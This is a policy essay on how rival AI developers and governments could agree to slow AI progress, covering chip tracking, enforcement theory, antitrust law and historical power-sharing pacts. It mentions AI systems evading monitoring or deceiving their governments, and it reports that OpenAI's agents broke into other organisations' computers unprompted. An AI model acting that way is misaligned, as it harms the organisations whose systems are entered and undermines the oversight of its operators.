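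Larsen and colleagues worry more that, under a limit on loss, researchers could keep discovering better training methods without applying them. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or the company broke it, and a thief who stole the methods could do so even sooner. They would therefore also limit research into better pretraining methods. They still support Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because a real standard that slows progress somewhat would be easier to improve than no standard.

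The two companies disagree less than it first appears. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" besides perplexity, and Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these would be harder to game than perplexity alone. A company that moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning might keep its loss above the limit, but its capability score would still rise.

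If the companies use several measures, however, they must decide what counts as a breach when the measures disagree. They could agree that exceeding the limit on any one measure triggers an inspection, and let an adjudicator decide whether there was a breach. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki does not say who the adjudicator would be. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are currently comparable. The adjudicator would therefore also need a shared test, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build fairly easily.

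The exchange may matter as much as the measure. OpenAI revealed something useful to its rivals, and within two weeks Anthropic did the same, though no agreement required it. Anthropic also says it will share more data with OpenAI and others. Small, reciprocal steps like these let rivals learn about each other at low risk. So far, though, each company has published figures that only it can check.

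### Checking compliance between countries

American companies could in principle admit the same evaluators. The United States and China are much less likely to let each other's experts into their best laboratories, so researchers have looked for things inspectors could check from further away. The most promising is the supply of specialised chips, which few companies can make.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, begin with how to locate AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Alternatively, new chips could report their own location, which a verifier would confirm by timing their responses to servers around the world. This is less intrusive but requires chips that are very hard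 to tamper with. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

Inspectors must next establish what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and a verifier could re-run a sample of the jobs in a facility that both countries trust. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

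The less computing a forbidden run needs, the more of a data centre's use inspectors must account for. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a forbidden run would take 2 million chip-hours, inspectors can rule one out that month by accounting for a little over 72 per cent of the total. If better methods cut the requirement to 500,000, they must account for more than 93 per cent. At 100,000, they must account for nearly 99 per cent, and would also need to watch many smaller data centres that they could once ignore.

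Training methods are improving in this way. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above that level. A treaty that banned only larger runs would have missed most of Anthropic's progress this year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

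Scher and Thiergart also describe physical restrictions that would make some of this accounting unnecessary. Chips that can exchange only a little data with the outside world can still answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. Limiting chips in this way would probably require only minor changes to existing technology. A separate tamper-resistant processor could check that a chip was doing its declared job without revealing the details. These restrictions work best for pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use because it consists largely of a model producing answers. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may also have to cover the later stages of training.

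Governments might also want to test each other's models. A secure area on a chip could run an agreed test while hiding the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. Existing chips may not be secure against a determined government, and the tests are still immature. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day inspect everything and report only the result. That would be very useful, but two governments that feared their own AI systems might deceive them would have trouble agreeing on one to trust.

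Limits on research would address the cause of the problem, since better methods let each chip do more. They are also the hardest limits to verify. Inspectors could ration the computing power that experiments need, but an experiment usually needs far less than a full training run. Inspectors would also have to read researchers' code and question them about their work. Few governments would accept such intrusion from a rival, and companies would fear the theft of their best ideas.

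In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, given political will and some cooperation from the country under inspection. But they said most of the technical methods would first need years of development, and the efficiency gains they listed among the main difficulties have continued since. Inspectors could use the older methods now, and counting chips would still reveal a very large project.

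Interviews and protection for whistle-blowers have strong precedents, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to work for a wide range of claims. They would be harder to arrange in China, where an employee who reported a breach to foreigners would risk prison. But they would remain as useful if training came to need much less computing, because the members of a team that trained a dangerous model on few chips would still know what they had done.

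## Making a breach costly

Finding a breach achieves little if the company that committed it loses nothing. The other parties and their supporters can punish the company together by withdrawing money, labour or cooperation, or an outside authority such as a court can punish it. Political pacts have mostly had to rely on joint punishment. American AI companies are also subject to courts and regulators, but the courts may treat an agreement to slow down as illegal.

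### Why rulers get away with breaking limits

Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that rulers will respect limits on their power, even when nobody above them can enforce those limits, if they expect a breach to lose them too much of the support they need. But people have to withdraw their support together, which is difficult.

Suppose a ruler takes 3 units from the merchants and leaves the landowners alone (the numbers are invented). Each group that resists loses 1 unit, and the merchants get their 3 back only if both groups resist.

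| | Landowners resist | Landowners stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants resist | Merchants lose 1, landowners lose 1 | Merchants lose 4, landowners lose nothing |
| Merchants stay quiet | Merchants lose 3, landowners lose 1 | Merchants lose 3, landowners lose nothing |

The landowners do better by staying quiet whatever the merchants do. The merchants can see this, so they stay quiet too, and the ruler keeps the money.

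The landowners may change their minds if they could be next. Suppose that abandoning the merchants ends all cooperation between the two groups, and that the ruler then takes 3 from the landowners with probability q in each later period. If a loss counts for a tenth less with each period of delay, the landowners' expected losses total 27q. Paying 1 to resist now is worthwhile if q is above about 4 per cent. A clever ruler will share the proceeds to discourage resistance. If he robbed the merchants in every period and passed 1 of the 3 to the landowners each time, they would resist only if q was above about 41 per cent.

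Even groups with good reason to defend each other must first agree that the ruler has done something wrong. Merchants may call a new tax theft while landowners consider it lawful. As long as they disagree, neither can count on the other to resist, and the ruler can violate one group's rights at a time.

Weingast's main example is England in the 1680s. Charles II rewrote the charters of many towns to remove his Whig opponents from power, and the Tories mostly approved. His brother James II then used similar methods against the Tories. In 1688 leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed what James had done wrong, so that both parties would recognise the same acts as violations if a later king tried them.

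A written pact can do the same. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, call such a line a focal point, meaning something people can coordinate on because each expects the others to. They write that rival elites often create focal points through pacts during crises. They add that a constitution must also protect what powerful groups value most and adapt when circumstances change.

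Writing the line down is not enough, though. Mittal and Weingast cite research finding that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years, even though nearly all of those countries had written rules. Laboratory evidence suggests that people also need to communicate. Cason and Mui (2014), in *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, ran experiments in which a leader could take money from subordinates. Playing repeatedly was "far from sufficient" to deter the leader, and whether the subordinates could talk to each other mattered much more.

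### Who could punish an AI developer

Weingast wrote about states, so applying his model to an AI developer is an inference. But a developer depends on customers, staff, investors and suppliers much as a ruler depends on supporters, and like a ruler, it can buy them off separately.

Staff are probably the most powerful of these groups. In November 2023, Altman quickly returned to OpenAI after more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They were defending an executive, and perhaps the value of their shares, rather than a safety rule. Still, the episode shows how fast staff can act when they all see the same event and agree about what it means.

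A vaguer promise produced a much weaker reaction. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. The company disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. Both of the team's leaders left, but there was no mass revolt. OpenAI had not said how much computing power the team would get in any one year, so there was no date on which outsiders could say it had broken the promise.

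Customers have a weaker motive to punish. A company that breaks a speed limit will usually have a better product to sell, while much of the danger falls on people who never bought it. Investors also gain if the breach puts their company ahead. Both groups are like the landowners who received part of the ruler's takings. They might turn against a developer if they expected lawsuits or expected many staff to leave, but they would then be following other punishers. Large customers could commit in advance through contracts that let them leave without penalty if a named auditor found a breach.

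Rivals have the strongest motive to punish a breach, but the obvious way to do so is to start racing again, which hurts them too. They could instead jointly threaten to boycott chip and cloud suppliers that keep serving the cheater, but that would be legally dangerous. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled that dress designers could not jointly boycott shops that sold copies of their designs, even if the copying was wrongful.

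All of these groups are more likely to act together if the agreement names an event that none of them can explain away, such as a large training run without an auditor's certificate. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that people who punish breaches without a central enforcer need a shared standard of what deserves punishment. An institution that spells out this standard can give it something like the force of law, provided its rules are clear, stable, open and universal. For AI developers, that institution could be the adjudicator who decides whether a run counts, even without the power to fine anyone.

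### The chemical industry without sanctions

The chemical industry provides good evidence of what happens when an industry writes rules and nobody punishes those who ignore them. After the Bhopal disaster, the main American chemical industry association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to commit to codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. In the programme's early years the association did not require outside inspections and, as far as the public could tell, did not expel anyone for failing to comply.

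Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using official records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 American plants, owned by some 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. Since big plants emit more than small ones, they compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They then compared firms in the programme with firms outside it.

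Members' plants improved more slowly than non-members'. Firms that were dirtier for their size and sector were more likely to join, which fits the suspicion that some wanted the reputation without the expense. It also complicates the comparison, because firms with worse records may have had harder problems to fix. The industry became cleaner overall during the period, but King and Lenox found no sign that the programme was responsible.

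In 2013 Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that plants in the programme had far fewer accidents than they would have had otherwise. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. A firm therefore has more reason to follow the accident rules voluntarily than the pollution rules.

The White House accord has no penalties for a breach either. If AI companies behave like chemical companies, they will use it to get better at preventing failures that embarrass them or damage their own systems, but will probably do less about risks to everyone else. The chemical association later made outside certification compulsory. The accord has asked for external auditors from the start, but a bad audit still needs to have consequences.

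### South Africa's Constitutional Court

South Africa gave an outside body, the Constitutional Court, the final say on whether its permanent constitution kept the promises in the interim one. The court applied 34 principles that negotiators had fixed in 1993, covering matters such as fundamental rights, independent courts and the powers of the provinces. An elected Constitutional Assembly had two years to write the permanent text. A summary of the court's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa 1996* (1996) describes the interim constitution as a bridge between the old order and the new.

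The assembly adopted its text in May 1996 by 421 votes to 2. The judges heard objections for nine days in July and refused to certify the text on 6 September. They found, among other faults, that it gave the provinces substantially less power than before, made the bill of rights too easy to amend and shielded a labour law from constitutional review. This was a bold decision for eleven unelected judges, given the elected assembly's vote.

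The politicians obeyed within weeks, passing an amended text on 11 October. The Constitutional Court of South Africa approved it on 4 December in *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996). The provinces still had slightly less power than under the interim constitution, but the test was whether they had substantially less, and they no longer did.

The judges had no army to enforce their ruling, and the ANC may have obeyed it mainly because the rejected text had no legal force. The interim constitution stayed in place until the court was satisfied, so the ANC could not get the constitution it wanted by ignoring the ruling. The ANC also held 312 of the assembly's 490 seats, 15 short of the two-thirds it needed to pass a text alone, so it had to keep other parties on its side.

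The ruling was also easy to obey. The judges praised the text as a whole, listed its faults precisely and said they should not be hard to fix. Many of the judges had opposed apartheid, which made it hard for the ANC to accuse them of working for the old regime. The government was also already used to obeying the court. When the court struck down President Mandela's changes to a local government law in 1995, he publicly accepted the decision at once.

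For all these reasons, we can't tell how the ANC would have reacted to a ruling that deprived it of something vital. The court probably also worked as Weingast's model suggests. Once it had listed the faults, every party, official and foreign investor would have recognised defiance. Mittal and Weingast similarly argue that the US Supreme Court helps people coordinate by creating new focal points. They add that its power depends on public support, and that the public has retaliated when the court strayed too far from what people supported, as in the 1930s.

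An AI agreement could use the same kind of default as South Africa did. At present a developer may train and release a model unless somebody stops it, and a lawsuit to stop it could take years. If cloud companies supplied computing power for the largest training runs only after an adjudicator had certified them, delay would hurt the developer instead of everyone else. This would not stop a developer that owned enough chips, as Google does.

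### What the law can reach now

Regulators can already enforce some of the promises AI companies have made, without a new pact. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" (law quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor would be an obvious target. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

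The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It typically obtains an order, often by settlement, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to one such order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. The FTC has also obtained settlements that require companies to delete software built from data they should not have used. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models trained on its users' pictures.

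This route can't make a company promise anything, and it does little about a promise that a company openly withdraws, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. It may also lead companies to promise less, because lawyers who read about the subpoenas will want the next safety commitment worded as an aim.

States can sue separately. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of the company's inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Such a suit can force the company to hand over internal records, and a court can award money or order changes. But it is a poor way to enforce a limit on how fast companies develop AI, because the state has to show more than that OpenAI trained a model faster than its rivals wanted.

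California also has a law, in force since January 2026, that comes closer to making voluntary promises binding. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. But each company still writes its own framework, and $1 million is trivial to any of the leading developers.

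The European Union has stronger powers. Since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. The Commission can enforce Europe's own rules on testing, reducing risks and reporting incidents, but not a private agreement between American companies. Some lawyers also argue that a research exemption puts tests inside a laboratory outside its authority.

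The fines look small beside what a company might gain by cheating. In the game between two developers, a company with a 0.6 chance of winning a permanent lead gained 5.6 by cheating. That is about $31 billion at the crude exchange rate used earlier, where 3 stands for Anthropic's revenue in its third quarter. European fines depend on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, so the most the Commission could fine it today is about $138 million, less than its current revenue for a single day. A full year at its current revenue would raise the maximum to only about $2 billion. If the Commission had an even chance of proving its case, the fine would have to be about $63 billion to deter cheating.

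Taking away a cheater's gains would deter cheating better than a fine. If regulators could stop a company from selling or using the forbidden model, they might reduce its chance of a permanent lead from 0.6 to 0.4. Cheating would then be worth 28.4, less than the 30 from pacing, even without a fine. The Commission's power over market access is therefore probably more useful than its power to fine, but it covers only Europe, so a company could keep using the model in California to build the next one.

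Under a contract between the developers, each company might deposit money with a bank and lose it if an arbitrator found a breach. Arbitration would be much faster than a public investigation. But American courts will not enforce a payment meant purely as punishment, so the sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the harm a breach would cause. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, and a court will not enforce one that breaks competition law.

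Within one country, new legislation could cover almost everything these routes miss, including the speed of development. It could also give inspectors a right of entry. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs them with the threat of severe fines. He compares evaluators without such backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. However, Congress would have to pass the law and then pay for enough inspectors who understood what they were inspecting.

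### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, has prohibited agreements "in restraint of trade" since 1890. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But agreements to fix prices or restrict output are normally illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

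Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, under which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the companies set it up:

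| Design | What the developers do | Risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because they have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when a model fails | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when it reports a failure by any of them | Easier to defend, but still looks like a joint restraint |
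| Legal requirement | They obey a law that orders them to pause | None |

Safety may be no defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because cheap engineering endangered the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people outside the market. But a company would have to risk years in court to find out, and anyone who proved a loss could claim three times the damage.

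This conflicts with Weingast's advice. A pact holds better if it states exactly what each party must do, how the others will check, and what happens after a breach. Felstead notes that these features would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

Conditional promises looked attractive as a way to start small, but they carry some legal risk too. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told investors on a conference call how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had agreed to nothing. A public offer to slow down on safety grounds is much easier to defend than an offer on prices, but a cautious developer would still have a lawyer review it first.

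### Whether rivals need an exemption

The case for an exemption is that companies avoid even harmless cooperation when the law is unclear. Anthropic asked for official guidance as early as 2024. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, and an earlier article in Lawfare suggested copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The government has withdrawn its old guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center.

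*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration dismissed this request. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The combination is less suspicious than he suggests, since a company that feared a dangerous race might reasonably ask for either.

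Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety, ABC News reported. The lawyer Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. They have a point, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and a company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without asking a rival.

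Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has what they consider real leadership. So they accept that the companies should talk, but not that the companies need an exemption to do it. Their distrust is easy to understand, because an agreement among today's leading developers could turn into the kind of cartel that Przeworski feared.

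Many competition lawyers share at least part of this view. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts whether an agreed slowdown would need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the leading developers had already shown they could not be trusted to put safety first, and preferred direct regulation. Several liked the idea of business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan.

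Such guidance would be enough for joint testing, reporting incidents or agreeing on how to measure a model, but not for the common limits that Pachocki and Amodei want. A letter from the Justice Department does not stop a state or a customer from suing, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal policy. Altman's remark and the request for an exemption concern different kinds of cooperation, so they are compatible.

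A common limit on development requires a statute. Congress could set the limit itself, which would answer most of the objections to an exemption because the companies would no longer be writing their own rules. If Congress can't agree on a limit, a narrow exemption might be the next best option. It could cover only a published limit that the government had approved, exclude prices, wages and hiring, and admit any developer that accepted the terms. The government did something similar in 2020, when it used the Defense Production Act to let competing firms coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic under official supervision. An exemption with a fixed expiry date would expose the pact to the dangers of a known end, so Congress should review it well in advance.

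The companies can lobby together for either kind of law without an antitrust exemption. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors who jointly lobby the government do not break the Sherman Act, even when the law they want would restrict competition.

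## Rivals and publics left out of the agreement

Any law or agreement on the pace of AI would affect far more people than the few who negotiate it. Some of those left out are rivals strong enough to wreck the deal. The rest are the public, who usually can't stop a deal but have to live under it. Leaving out a strong rival puts an agreement at risk immediately, while leaving out the public tends to cause trouble much later, often after its signers have left office.

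### Spoilers

A spoiler is a party that is able and willing to wreck a pact, from inside or outside. The political scientist Stephen Stedman made the term standard in a 1997 article, *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, which sorted armed groups by what they wanted. A limited spoiler has a particular grievance, such as its followers' safety, and will stop once that grievance is addressed. A total spoiler wants all the power and uses any concession to regroup. A greedy spoiler asks for more when the risks are low and less when they are high.

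Stedman advised meeting a limited spoiler's demands where possible. He recommended using force against a total spoiler or convincing it that the deal would go ahead without it. South Africa's main parties put this second kind of pressure on Inkatha when they refused to move the election date.

Misjudging a spoiler can be disastrous. In August 1993 Rwanda's government and rebels signed a peace agreement that excluded the CDR, an extremist Hutu party. Excluding it may well have been right, but the outside powers behind the agreement had no plan for containing the extremists, who had allies in the government and the army. In April 1994 the extremists began a genocide that killed at least half a million people.

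Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major later objected that a party's aims are hard to judge and change with its chances of winning. A group that settles for a few cabinet seats when it is weak may want to rule the whole country once it thinks it can win. They thought negotiators should worry less about a rival's character and more about what it could gain by wrecking the deal. This seems the safer approach for AI too, since a developer can undermine a limit on the speed of development without violence, just by continuing to train.

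### Karl's critique of pacts

In *Dilemmas of Democratization in Latin America* (1990), Terry Lynn Karl argued that pacts stabilise a new democracy by restricting it. The signatories agree in advance that elections won't decide certain questions, usually those about property and the army. They also persuade their own followers to stay off the streets. Generals and landowners accept elections because these restrictions protect their interests, but the same restrictions limit what the poor can gain by voting.

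Karl observed that no stable democracy in Latin America had come out of a transition in which mass movements took control from the old ruling classes, even briefly, and she did not conclude that countries should avoid pacts. But she worried that the restrictions would outlast the danger that had justified them, because the people the restrictions protected would be able to keep them in place.

### Colombia's National Front

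From the late 1940s, supporters of Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties fought a civil war that killed roughly 200,000 people. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla seized power in 1953, during the war. In 1956 the two parties' leaders began meeting in Spain to plan a joint return to government, and Rojas fell in May 1957. Under their agreement, the National Front, the parties took turns in the presidency from 1958 to 1974. They divided the cabinet, Congress, the courts and public jobs equally, and no other party could hold a seat.

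The arrangement achieved its main purpose. Neither party had to fear losing an election, so they had no need to fight over one. Killing between their followers had largely ended by the mid-1960s, and Colombia avoided the military coups that overthrew elected governments in Brazil, Argentina and Chile.

But elections changed so little that voters had few reasons to take part. Turnout in congressional elections fell from nearly 70 per cent in 1958 to under 40 per cent in 1964. Opponents could compete only as dissident Liberals or Conservatives. In 1970, when it was a Conservative's turn to be president, Rojas ran as a Conservative against the official candidate, Misael Pastrana. Early returns on the night of 19 April put Rojas ahead. The government then stopped radio stations from broadcasting the count, and Pastrana won by about 63,000 votes.

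Historians still argue about whether there was fraud. Many of Rojas's supporters were sure there was, and some of them helped found an armed group, the 19th of April Movement, or M-19. In 1985 it seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá. About a hundred people died there, most of them during the army's assault, including eleven Supreme Court judges. M-19 gave up its weapons in 1990. Within a year it won 19 of the 70 elected seats in the assembly that wrote a new constitution.

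In hindsight, M-19 looks like a limited spoiler, and a fair chance to compete might have satisfied it twenty years earlier. But the National Front can't be blamed for all of Colombia's later war. The largest guerrilla army, the FARC, grew out of conflicts over land in the 1960s, and the Cuban revolution inspired other guerrilla groups. The power-sharing also lasted longer than planned. After 1974 the constitution still entitled the runner-up party to a share of government posts, and no president formed a one-party cabinet until 1986.

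### Chile's appointed senators

Chile's bargain was more one-sided. General Augusto Pinochet lost an October 1988 plebiscite on whether he should stay in power, but he still commanded the army, and the constitution was written to suit him. The opposition agreed to work within that constitution in return for amendments, which voters approved in July 1989.

That December the opposition coalition won 22 of the 38 elected seats in the Senate. The constitution added nine senators chosen by the old regime's institutions, which left the coalition short of a majority, with 22 votes out of 47. The electoral law gave each district two seats, and a list could take both only if it won twice as many votes as its nearest rival. The right could therefore hold half the elected seats with little more than a third of the vote. The president could not dismiss the heads of the armed forces, and Pinochet remained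 head of the army until 1998. The military also received a tenth of the state copper company's export revenue.

In exchange, Chile got civilian government without another coup, though Pinochet put troops on alert in 1990 and again in 1993, when investigators were looking into his family's finances. Poverty fell from about 39 per cent in 1990 to about 14 per cent in 2006, by the official measure of the time. Much of that decline came from economic growth, which would probably have been slower if the country had expected a coup.

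The appointed Senate seats lasted until the reforms of 2005, which also let the president dismiss military commanders. The right had blocked earlier attempts at reform. By 2005, centre-left presidents had been in office for fifteen years and had some influence over who got the appointed seats, so the right gave up a privilege that no longer benefited it much.

Other parts lasted even longer. Chile first used a new electoral system in 2017 and repealed the law on copper revenue in 2019. That October, a 30-peso rise in Santiago's metro fares set off huge protests, where a popular slogan was that the problem was thirty years, not thirty pesos. In 2020, 78 per cent of voters chose to replace the constitution. Voters then rejected a left-wing draft by 62 per cent in 2022 and a conservative one by 56 per cent in 2023, so the much-amended 1980 text remains in force.

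Those two rejections suggest that the protected privileges were not the main grievance, because replacing the text should have been easier if they were. People were also angry about pensions, health care and inequality. Still, when a constitution begins as one side's condition for leaving power, other people have trouble accepting it as their own.

### Who is outside the White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord in September, but many other important ones did not. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and all other Chinese developers are also outside the accord, as are Mistral, the leading French developer, and all the newer American companies, such as Thinking Machines.

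None of the rivals left out could wreck the accord as it stands, because it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. They could wreck a future limit, and some are much more likely to try than others. Microsoft and Amazon own much of the computing power that other developers rent, and both have large investments in companies that signed. They would probably join a limit that treated them fairly, so they are limited spoilers at most. A small American developer has less power, but researchers who disliked the limit could move there.

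Makers of open-weight models pose a different problem, because anyone can download their models and, with enough chips, train them further. Many of the Chinese companies release such models, as does Mistral, and some signatories, including OpenAI, have also released them. A developer could promise to stop releasing new models, but nobody can recall the ones already public, so a later agreement would not limit what people do with them.

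A limit agreed only among the leading developers delays a dangerous ability but does not stop others from getting it eventually. If open-weight models follow some months behind the frontier, people who want to misuse the ability will get it that much later than the leaders, and probably without safeguards. The leaders would have to use the delay to prepare defences, such as repairing the software that the next open model will be able to attack.

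### How far democracies can slow down alone

Berkowitz quotes Amodei's claim that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead those linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed it further, Amodei writes, the Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security.

If American companies slow down alone, the total delay before a rival catches up equals their lead, whatever speed they choose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. American companies could use up that lead by stopping completely for six months or by working at half speed for a year, and either way they would give up six months of progress.

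Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, and a six-month lead would give him at most half of that. His essays suggest that export controls on chips could lengthen the lead, and that an agreement with China could remove the limit the lead places on this extra time.

The ceiling may also be higher, because the calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If a third of Chinese progress comes from copying American companies, Chinese developers would slow by a sixth if those companies halved their speed. The lead would then last 18 months and allow nine months of delay.

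Sacks and others in Silicon Valley object that any slowdown lets adversaries without such scruples catch up. They share Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead but disagree with him about whether to give up any of the American lead. The objection has some force, because nobody can measure the lead precisely. A government might approve a five-month delay because it believed the lead was six months, and discover too late that it was four. If AI were by then speeding up its own development, the mistake could be permanent. But a lead doesn't make anyone safer from a system its own developers can't control unless some of that time is used for safety work.

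Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the idea of an AI race. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it is supposed to lead in. One country could have the best model while the other used AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A model with better test scores won't win a war for a country that lacks the minerals, energy and engineers to build drones. He thinks the advantage that matters is a specific one that is large and lasts long enough to use, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks the other side can't stop.

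Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when discussing China he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that it was running out of time to act. He cites an FP Analytics warning that China might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI development, before that lead became durable. Powell's declining country fights early for the same reason.

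Bauschard's argument about measurement is persuasive, and it weakens Sacks's case more than Amodei's. If a few months' lead matters less than people think, giving some of it up is less dangerous. And if the worst danger is losing control of the technology, China faces it too and has a selfish reason to slow down. But in September Berkowitz found no sign that anyone in China shared the American executives' second thoughts, so this reason may not yet matter much in Beijing.

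### The hotline and the chip rule

At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts considered the steps important.

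On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the next stage, ahead of the US and Chinese presidents' third meeting that year, in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A hotline could prevent a disaster even though it doesn't limit what either country may build. This summer OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. If similar agents got into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them, and a prompt American warning might settle the question. Limits might also follow, as they did in the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile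 crisis, and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had already been negotiating about tests for years, and no comparable talks on limiting AI were under way this autumn.

American chip policy has moved the other way. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such data centres abroad to reach chips they couldn't import. The rule took effect on 19 November, the second day of the Shenzhen summit. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it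 loses this access entirely.

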